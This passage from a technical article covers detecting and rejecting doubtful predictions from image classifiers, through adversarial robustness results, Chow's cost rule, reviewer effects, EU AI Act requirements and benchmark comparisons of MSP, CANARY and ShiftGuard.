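where n is the width of the image and k the width of the crop. For these sizes and a one-pixel shift, that is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee falls to 42%. The table shows the measured results with a random filter.

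| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Label changed by the worst one-pixel shift, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 73.3% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.1% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 84.1% | 82.7% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy as about one percentage point, which is roughly true of DINOv2, but the two CNNs lost about five. For ConvNeXt-T, that loss outweighs the benefit if only the label matters, since a random one-pixel shift had changed the label of just 3.9% of images before the repair. The repair also makes wrong answers as stable as right ones. It suits systems that need the same output from one video frame to the next more than those that need as few errors as possible.

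### What remains, and the case for further progress

Even with the best published training, a network misclassifies a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the largest transformer in the comparison misclassifies 29% of images and ConvNeXt-L misclassifies 40%. Larger changes, or changes measured in another way, cause more errors.

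Natural errors also remain, and more training data alone does not reliably remove them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 networks and includes results for the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The network with the lowest rate of successful corruptions, 9.6%, had trained on 142 million images. Four networks trained on 22 billion images had rates between 16.7% and 37.5%.

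Results from the past few years give reason to expect further progress. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% for Madry's network to 66% in 2020 and 75% in 2024, while clean accuracy rose from 87% to about 94%. Each advance came partly from something earlier methods lacked, such as synthetic images, better-matched sizes of network and training set, or features borrowed from a diffusion model. Several of these advances raised clean and robust accuracy together, which would be surprising if networks were already close to a fundamental trade-off between the two. The robust network ViT-g/14 also reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, more than many ordinary CNNs.

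The forecast of 10³⁰ operations is consistent with this record because it covers only the case in which researchers scale up the present method. It means that further large gains on CIFAR-10 will probably have to come from new methods. An engineer who must deploy a CNN now can't count on those and will have to plan for the errors that current training leaves.

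## When rejecting a doubtful prediction is worth its cost

The case for adding an error detector to a network rests on five claims:

1. Some errors remain after the best available prevention.
2. Many of them would go unnoticed without a detector.
3. Errors leave traces that a detector can measure.
4. A person or another system can take over when the detector flags a prediction.
5. Reviewing the flagged predictions costs less than the errors it prevents.

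If any one of these is false, the detector isn't worth having.

### Errors that remain, and whether anyone notices them

Better prevention may eventually make detectors unnecessary for adversarial errors, but some natural errors are harder to prevent. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes errors that occur where two classes overlap. A distant, blurred animal may be a fox or a dog, and more training images won't help because the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell which. The survey calls withholding an answer in such cases ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection is for images unlike anything in the training set, such as a horse shown to a network that knows only cats, dogs and foxes. More varied training images help with novelty, but no training set covers every possible situation.

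Errors can go unnoticed in an automated system. A person who sees the label "fox" under a picture of a cat will spot the mistake, but nobody may be looking at the picture. Wrong answers also tend to have a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP), but this helps only if some rule acts on it, and such a rule is already a simple detector.

Classifiers also assign very high probabilities to some wrong predictions. When Gorbett and Blanchard attacked an ImageNet classifier with a repeated-step method, the images that fooled it had an average MSP of nearly 100%, compared with 80% for correctly classified photographs. An operator who relied only on low probabilities to spot errors would have trusted the attacked images more than the ordinary ones.

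Those images still left traces in the network's inner activations, and a detector trained on that attack separated them almost perfectly from correct predictions. Other errors may leave no trace that a given detector can pick up, and an attacker who knows the detector can try to remove the traces. A detector can still be useful if it misses some errors, and how many it has to catch depends on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take.

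### Chow's rule

Let p be the chance that a prediction is wrong, Cₑ the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and Cᵣ the cost of a review. Suppose that a correct prediction costs nothing and that the reviewer is always right. Accepting the prediction costs p · Cₑ on average, while rejecting it costs Cᵣ. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p · Cₑ > Cᵣ, or p > Cᵣ / Cₑ.

This is Chow's rule, described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should reject every prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the MSP were an accurate probability, the threshold would be 0.95. The threshold of 0.80 in the earlier example of ten cats, dogs and foxes would suit a system in which an error costs five times as much as a review.

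With two classes, the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without labelled images. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In the ten-image example, the six accepted predictions had MSPs that imply chances of error of 1%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 19%. These add up to 0.48 expected errors, and one of the six was wrong. Six predictions are too few to reveal overconfidence, but the same comparison on thousands of labelled images would.

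Some mistakes cost more than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule in a form that allows for this: find the answer with the lowest expected cost, and reject if even that costs more than a review. Suppose the animal classifier controls the door of a henhouse. Mistaking a fox for another animal costs 20, any other mistake costs 2 and a review costs 1. For the image with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the expected costs are

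- "cat": 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.28
- "dog": 0.67 × 2 + 0.09 × 20 = 3.14
- "fox": (0.67 + 0.24) × 2 = 1.82.

The cheapest answer is "fox", although it is the least probable, and a review is cheaper still.

Often nobody can measure errors and reviews on the same scale, for example when errors cause injuries and reviews take working hours. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives. The engineer can set a maximum error rate for accepted predictions and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. They proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks predictions by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold. A team that can review 500 of 10,000 images a day can therefore set coverage at 95% without agreeing on how many hours of review preventing an injury is worth.

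Chow's rule assumes that p is known exactly, but a network only estimates it. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule may then not give the best threshold, and prefer to choose one from the detector's measured rates of hits and false alarms. Small inaccuracies often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If the system accepts anything above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If the network is more overconfident about some classes than others, an engineer can set a threshold for each class, but this takes more data.

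### The same detector at two error rates

A real detector flags some correct predictions and misses some errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct predictions. Suppose also that an error costs 20, a review costs 1, and reviewers are always right. The table shows the results for two networks that each classify 10,000 images.

| | Network with 500 errors | Network with 10 errors |
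|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 | 8 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 950 | 999 |
| Images to review | 1,350 | 1,007 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 2 |
| Cost without the detector | 10,000 | 200 |
| Cost with the detector | 3,350 | 1,047 |

The detector cuts the first network's costs by two-thirds but makes the second network's costs five times as high, even though it tells errors from correct predictions equally well for both. The results differ because 30% of the images it flags for the first network are errors, well above Chow's threshold of 5%, while only 0.8% of those it flags for the second are errors.

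For the second network, the detector prevents 8 errors at the price of 1,007 reviews. It pays only if an error costs more than 1,007/8, or about 126 times as much as a review. In general, if e is the network's error rate, d the share of errors caught and a the share of correct predictions flagged, the detector pays when

Cₑ / Cᵣ > 1 + a(1 − e) / (d · e).

With this detector and an error cost of 20, the network has to make more than about 65 errors in 10,000 predictions.

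A network with few errors may still benefit from a detector with a stricter threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold lowers the share of errors caught to 40% and the share of correct predictions flagged to 0.1%. For the second network, the detector catches 4 errors and raises 10 false alarms. The 6 missed errors at 20 each and the 14 flagged predictions at 1 each bring the total cost to 134, compared with 200 without a detector. Whether a detector can achieve both rates depends on how well it ranks predictions.

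The table also shows how much prevention is worth. Per 10,000 images, the second network costs 200 without a detector, while the first costs 3,350 with one. Replacing the first network with the second is therefore worth up to 3,150 per 10,000 images to an operator. A detector can save less as the network improves.

Error rates in use also change with conditions. Suppose a network makes 10 errors in 10,000 predictions on clear days and 500 in fog. The detector loses 847 per 10,000 images on clear days and saves 6,650 in fog, so it gives a net saving only if more than 11% of the images are foggy. That assumes it raises no more false alarms in fog than on clear days, which is doubtful, since correct predictions on foggy images probably look unusual too. An operator who can recognise fog could instead use the detector only on foggy days.

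### Networks that nobody can change

Unlike adversarial training, detection can leave the classifier unchanged. This helps when the operator has no training images, buys predictions from a supplier who keeps the weights private, or uses a classifier that a regulator has approved in a fixed form.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways to build a reject option. A separate detector uses only the image to determine whether to pass it to the classifier. It works with any classifier and saves computation on the images it blocks, but it usually catches only novel images because it has no measure of the classifier's uncertainty. A dependent detector uses the classifier's output, such as its probabilities, so it can also catch ambiguous images, and engineers can add it to an existing network. An integrated detector is part of the classifier and trains with it, which can improve both but requires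 a network that can be retrained.

Franc and colleagues developed methods that learn an uncertainty score for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are hidden. The engineer still needs labelled examples that show where the classifier makes mistakes.

Gorbett and Blanchard imagine a car whose older vision model still fails in some situations, such as in bad weather or when it encounters an exotic animal. Engineers collect the images on which the model failed, train a detector on its inner activations and use the detector to tell the driver when to take over. Gorbett and Blanchard did not test this in a car. The method requires access to the activations, which a supplier may not provide.

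Adding a detector changes the product even if the classifier is unaltered and keeps its measured accuracy, because the system now withholds some answers and sends work to people. A regulator may want evidence that this makes the whole system safer.

### When there is no time to hand over

At 100 km/h, a car covers nearly 140 metres in five seconds. If the driver needs that long to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, an alarm about an obstacle 50 metres ahead comes too late. The car then needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down, waiting for more video frames or relying on another sensor.

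An automatic fallback can also be harmful. Needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash, so the cost of rejection, Cᵣ, must include that risk. If needless braking is half as bad as missing an obstacle, under Chow's rule the car should brake only when the chance of error is above 50%. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, has a lower Cᵣ, so it is justified at a lower chance of error.

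False alarms add up quickly in video. A system that makes one prediction per second and flags 10% of its correct ones raises almost 360 false alarms an hour. A driver would soon ignore them or switch the system off. In an office, false alarms waste working time. At 30 seconds per image, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to check the 1,007 flagged images from the more accurate network, and would find about one error an hour.

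### What people do with rejected predictions

All of these sums assume that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong on a share h of the flagged images, and their mistakes cost as much as the network's, rejection costs Cᵣ + h · Cₑ and Chow's threshold rises to

p > Cᵣ / Cₑ + h.

A reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time raises the break-even threshold from 5% to 8%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also includes the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate in its thresholds. If reviewers got about a quarter of the 1,350 flagged images wrong for the network with 500 errors, their mistakes would cancel out the detector's saving.

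That error rate is plausible for hard cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using real but slightly altered patient records. A model estimated from chest X-rays, laboratory results and other data whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On the diagnoses where nearly all the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians who didn't see them chose correctly 62% of the time. Clinicians who saw them chose correctly 50% of the time, which suggests that they trusted the model too much.

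In a third condition, which tested rejection, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked alone. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

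Simulations of rejection usually assume that people who receive a rejected case decide as if no AI were involved, but these clinicians did not. Their detector was also much better than any on the market, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. With a real detector, clinicians would still see some of the wrong predictions.

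What people are told when a model hands them a case also affects their decisions. In the image task of *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people made better decisions when told that the model had deferred. Also showing them the model's uncertain prediction could make their decisions worse, especially when the prediction was wrong. The paper cautions that this result may not carry over to other tasks or to people with different levels of expertise. An engineer might still start by hiding rejected predictions, then test whether showing them helps.

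*READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in business, argues that the share of cases a system defers can't show whether the system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases afterwards. For example, the false gun alert at Kenwood High School led to harm even though reviewers had cancelled it. A fair test of a detector therefore has to measure the final decisions that people and the classifier make together.

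### Rejections that fall unevenly

A confidence threshold rejects some kinds of image more often than others. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using a training set in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the images. An MSP threshold that rejected about 10% of all X-rays rejected 48.3% of the rarer class. Two methods that also learn from human decisions rejected 38.1% and 46.0% of it. When the team made one CIFAR-10 class rare in training in another test, that class's share of the images rejected by MSP rose from 6.8% to 27.3%.

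This isn't necessarily a fault, because a network usually makes more errors on classes it has rarely seen, and a good detector should flag those classes more often. But it changes the mix of classes that reviewers see. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each sort 150 rejected galaxy photographs into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw mostly one kind of galaxy made more mistakes on that kind than people who saw a balanced mix. The team tentatively suggests that people expect a mixture, so they begin to doubt their judgement after a long run of smooth galaxies. The participants needed no expertise, and specialists who know how common each class is might react differently.

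Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people missed more targets when no more than 10% of the images contained one. Researchers have found this effect in simulated airport screening with trained staff and in real breast cancer screening. In the table above, errors make up 30% of the flagged images for the first network but only 0.8% for the second, so reviewers of the second network's predictions may miss some of the 8 errors that the detector caught, which would make the detector even less worthwhile.

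Uneven rejection matters most when the images show people. If a face classifier makes more errors on women with darker skin, a good detector will flag more of their pictures, and those women will wait longer or face more questioning. A poor detector can also make the accepted predictions less accurate for a group. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures from one group and gets half of them right, with an MSP of 0.70 for the right answers and 0.95 for the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.80 rejects all the right answers and accepts all the wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted predictions falls from 50% to zero. Erik Jones and colleagues found a milder form of this on real data in 2020. Rejecting doubtful predictions raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for one of them. Operators should therefore measure coverage and error rates separately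 for each group.

### What laws and safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act covers both prevention and detection. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and some safety components of regulated products. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that use adversarial examples. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specifically require a reject option.

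Developers therefore have to decide what counts as enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis of these provisions, identifies several difficulties in applying them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, is more specific than the law. It lists an alert system that detects unusual behaviour and warns people when performance drops. An error detector could supply part of the evidence of compliance, alongside tests of robustness and cybersecurity.

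Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle laws, which are to include corresponding requirements later.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives operators a reason not to change an old classifier, because retraining it could bring the system under the Act. Adding a detector might do the same if it counts as a significant change.

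ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, ranks safety measures by priority. Manufacturers must first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. Under this order, a manufacturer must make any practicable improvement to the classifier before using an error detector to reduce the remaining risk.

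## Experiments that detect ordinary errors from the network's own outputs

The error detector that needs the least computation uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which every classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well the MSP separates wrong predictions from right ones by running trained networks on ordinary test images and comparing the MSPs of the two groups. They used CNNs for the two CIFAR datasets and a fully connected network for MNIST.

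| Test images | Network's error rate | Average MSP of wrong predictions | AUROC of MSP as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

The ranking was good, but many flagged predictions were correct. On CIFAR-10, an average of 43% of flagged predictions were errors across thresholds, compared with 5% for flagging at random.

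### Why an inflated probability can still rank errors

Suppose a network gives half of its predictions an MSP of 0.99, and 90% of these are right. It gives the other half 0.80, and 50% of these are right. Both probabilities are too high, but rejecting the second group still removes most of the errors. Now suppose another network is right 93% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.93. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate errors from correct predictions, so the AUROC is 0.5.

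Correcting overconfidence therefore does little to improve error detection. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a correction that preserves the order of the scores also preserves which predictions are accepted at a given coverage. The usual correction, dividing all the logits by a constant, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, an image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 0.91, and one with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has an MSP of 0.88. Halving the logits changes these to 0.69 and 0.73, which reverses the order. In tests on CIFAR-100, this correction improved calibration but hardly changed how well the scores ranked errors. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, but required five times the computation.

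### Margin, entropy and feature distance

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Two common alternatives take some account of it. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, and a small margin indicates doubt. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

entropy = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and, with three classes, reaches a maximum of ln 3, or 1.10, if all are equally likely.

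The cat from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. Its margin is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42 and its entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.83. A second image with probabilities of 0.665, 0.1675 and 0.1675 has the same MSP, but it is less doubtful than the first by margin (0.50) and more doubtful by entropy (0.87). Such disagreements rarely matter much in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy and got results very similar to those of MSP.

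A feature-distance score uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its logits. A simple version first rescales each number by its average and spread among correctly classified reference images. If u is the rescaled list for a new image, c the average list for reference images of the predicted class, and D the number of entries, then

distance = √( (1/D) · Σ (uᵢ − cᵢ)² ).

A large distance means the image is unusual for the class the network assigned to it. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training images or allow for correlations between features. The distance can provide information that MSP doesn't, because images with very different features can have the same MSP.

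### Risk-coverage curves

AUROC summarises a ranking, but an operator needs to know the error rate among accepted predictions at a particular coverage, which a risk-coverage curve shows. In the earlier table of ten cats, dogs and foxes, accepting the two predictions with the highest MSP gives no errors. Accepting three gives an error rate of 1/3, because the third is wrong. The rate is 1/6 for six predictions (60% coverage) and 3/10 for all ten.

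The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten images it is 0.20. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because a system that accepts every image also accepts the misclassified ones. If a is the network's accuracy, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to a coverage of a, and an error rate of 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. For the ten images this gives an AURC of 0.06. Subtracting this from 0.20 gives the excess AURC, 0.14, which measures the ranking without penalising the detector for the network's errors.

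### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Lowering the threshold until the error rate on some labelled images just reaches the target doesn't guarantee that rate on new images, because the labelled ones may have been easy by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), which tests such thresholds on signal data, warns against calling systems tuned this way "risk-controlled".

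Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method that allows for luck. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, and labelled images that played no part in training:

1. Sort the labelled images by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n predictions that it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate among accepted predictions.
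4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where j runs from 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. With no errors, it reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.05, 300 accepted images without an error give a bound of about 1%, while 60 give only about 5%. Because the search tries several thresholds, the method divides δ among them.

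Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as the confidence score and set δ at 0.001. The table shows what happened on separate test images.

| Images and CNN | Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
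| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The guarantee held throughout, but the share of images rejected varied widely. Limiting the error rate on ImageNet to 2% meant rejecting three-quarters of the photographs, though ResNet-50 could keep 59% of them if an answer counted as correct whenever the true class was among its top five predictions. The method works with any score, but a poor score leads to low coverage. *Learn then Test* (2021) extends the approach to other kinds of error and other decision rules.

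The guarantee covers the average error rate over accepted images, not the error rate for each image or class. A system with a 2% error rate on accepted images could still misclassify most of the fox images it accepts, if foxes are rare.

### Comparing detectors across kinds of failure

Researchers have proposed many scores to replace MSP, but have often tested them on only one kind of failure. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared such scores on six image datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and microscope images of tissue. The tests used ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes (such as new breeds of an animal) and images of classes missing from the training set.

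The table gives part of their results for a CNN, VGG-13, on CIFAR-100, as the AURC in per cent. "Dropout average" means running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averaging the probabilities. ConfidNet is an additional network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. The last row is for a method by DeVries and Taylor in which the classifier learns to output its own confidence.

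| Score | Ordinary images | New varieties | Corrupted images | New classes (CIFAR-10) | New classes (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.0 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| MSP, dropout average | 6.7 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| Largest logit | 8.8 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 27.0 |
| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 23.2 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Learned confidence | 9.1 | 24.1 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 33.8 |

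Some published alternatives beat the softmax scores on particular tests, but none did so across the whole range. ConfidNet's AURC on ordinary tissue images was 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for MSP, but on ordinary wildlife photographs it was 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for MSP. An engineer who chose ConfidNet because of the tissue results would have more than doubled the average error rate on the wildlife photographs.

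Part of the confusion came from comparing detectors by AUROC. Some detectors change how the classifier trains, so detectors are tested on different sets of errors. A detector that makes the classifier worse may add easily spotted errors, which raises its AUROC. AURC avoids this because it counts every error the system accepts, whatever the cause. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout average on ordinary CIFAR images, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave the lower AURC.

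A vision transformer had a lower AURC than the CNNs on most datasets, mainly because it made fewer errors. Its confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions about as well as the CNNs' scores did. Jaeger and colleagues also found that 32-bit arithmetic had rounded 82% of the transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 to exactly 1, so those predictions could no longer be ranked. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. The effect on the CNNs was small, but anyone comparing a new detector with MSP should check for it.

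MSP has remained hard to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared it with 18 other existing detectors on corrupted and unusual photographs. With the CNN ConvNeXt-B, only one had a higher average AUROC than MSP, and the difference was 0.0002.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Some of these detectors were built for a different task called out-of-distribution detection, which means finding images unlike the training data. A network may label a fox in fog correctly even if the training set contains nothing like it, and may label a blurred fox "dog" even if the training set contains similar images. An out-of-distribution detector should flag only the first image, and an error detector only the second. Both should flag an image whose true class is not among the network's labels, because any label the network gives it will be wrong.

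Jaeger and colleagues object to testing error detectors by whether they recognise unfamiliar images, because such a test penalises a detector for accepting a correct answer on an unusual image and rewards it for accepting a wrong answer on an ordinary one. In their comparison, scores such as the largest logit worked best on entirely new classes, but usually did worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on corrupted images and new varieties of known classes. The overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, can help to identify a new class.

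*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image isn't necessarily unfamiliar just because the network's prediction is uncertain or the image's features are unusual. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

Shin and Kim's results show that a method for detecting unfamiliar images can be poor at detecting errors. One such method scores each image by its distance from the nearest training images, whatever their class. When used to detect ConvNeXt-B's errors on shifted photographs, it had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 for MSP. Distance from the training images is little help in identifying wrong answers when nearly every image in the test is unusual.

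### CANARY: confidence plus a check on features

Shin and Kim looked for information in the features that MSP does not already contain. A network's main directions of variation mostly separate one class from another, and the logits already reflect them. Their detector, CANARY, removes those directions and checks whether what remains is typical of the predicted class. It leaves the classifier unchanged:

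1. Collect the features of correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from every image's features, leaving a remainder.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its remainder to the 100th nearest among training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the MSP into a similar share, s_m, so that a low value of either indicates doubt.
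5. Combine the two as w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on clean images.

Suppose a prediction has typical confidence (s_m = 0.5) but features more unusual than those of 99% of correct predictions (s_r = 0.01). For ConvNeXt-B, where w = 0.8, it gets the same score as a prediction for which both shares are 0.23. For ResNet-50, where w = 0.95, it gets the same score as one for which both are 0.41. The feature check therefore has little influence on ResNet-50's ranking.

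The main test ran five networks on 77 sets of images: the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet objects. CANARY matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of the 385 cases and on its AUROC in 379, and its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below MSP's. The table gives averages over the 77 sets, and its last column shows the reduction in AURC in percentage points.

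| Network | Design | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY | Reduction in average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CNN | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.04 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.76 |

CANARY correctly orders about 12 more pairs in every 10,000 for ResNet-50 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. The count of 382 shows that the method is safe to add, but does not measure how much it helps. It also overstates the independent evidence, because 375 of the 385 cases use altered copies of the same validation photographs. Shin and Kim also chose w using those photographs, although tuning a single weight carries little risk of overfitting.

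The gains were larger on some natural images. EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841 on ImageNet-R and from 0.802 to 0.820 on ObjectNet. ViT-B/16's AUROC on ObjectNet didn't change. In general, CANARY helped most where MSP ranked errors worst on clean images, so an engineer can estimate the benefit before deployment. The check adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, so even a small gain may be worth having.

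Other detectors sometimes did better than CANARY. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes reached an average AUROC of 0.801 with a ResNet-18, compared with 0.796 for CANARY and 0.792 for MSP. But in the ImageNet tests, it fell below MSP by as much as 0.066.

### ShiftGuard: feature distance and guaranteed coverage

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether feature distance lets a system accept more predictions at a guaranteed error rate. The study used only clean images. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. Feature distance was measured the simple way, from the average features of the predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images combined the scores into an estimated probability of error.

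Gogulapati set thresholds using up to 1,000 further labelled images and the same kind of bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv, with a target error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. "None" means that no threshold could guarantee this target.

| Score | AUROC | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 | Coverage, 250 labelled images | Coverage, 500 | Coverage, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
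| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Feature distance averaged 0.71 for wrong predictions and 0.56 for right ones, so it did contain some information. Adding it still made the ranking worse and reduced coverage by about 4 percentage points, even with 1,000 labelled images. With 250, the combined score couldn't support any guarantee at the 5% target. Proving the same error rate takes more labelled images when a score ranks more errors among the most confident predictions.

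The guarantees were conservative. With entropy as the score and 1,000 labelled images, the system accepted 846 images and made 15 errors on them, a rate of 1.8%. The error rate on the test images was 2.05%, but the upper bound was 4.0%. The bound was higher because it had to hold with 95% confidence for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. An engineer who tests fewer combinations could accept more images under the same target.

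Adding distance probably hurt because of how the scores were combined, since a combination that ignored distance would have kept an AUROC of 0.924. Gogulapati suggests that the regression learned to estimate the probability of error rather than to rank predictions, so noise in the distance reordered the many predictions with nearly equal, high confidence. Consistent with this, the three-score combination ranked errors worse than the combination of MSP and entropy but had a lower calibration error (1.9 versus 2.6 percentage points).

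Unlike ShiftGuard, CANARY removes the directions that MSP already reflects, chooses its weight to maximise AUROC, and usually gives MSP most of the weight, so the two studies are compatible. ShiftGuard is evidence against adding a basic distance with an ordinary regression, not against every use of features, and it covers only one training run of one network.

### Confident errors and changed conditions

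Low confidence can reveal errors on images for which the network spreads its probability over several classes. In Gogulapati's test, rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest maximum softmax probability (MSP) removed 425 of the 708 errors, or 60%. The half of predictions with the highest MSP contained only 8 errors.

It does much worse on photographs that the network confidently misclassifies. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's MSP had an AUROC of 0.554, and CANARY raised this only to 0.556. Shin and Kim point out that CANARY can't flag an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. For example, a photo of a fox that produces the features of an ordinary cat would pass both the confidence check and the feature check. Catching it requires other information, such as whether the label stays the same after a small change to the image.

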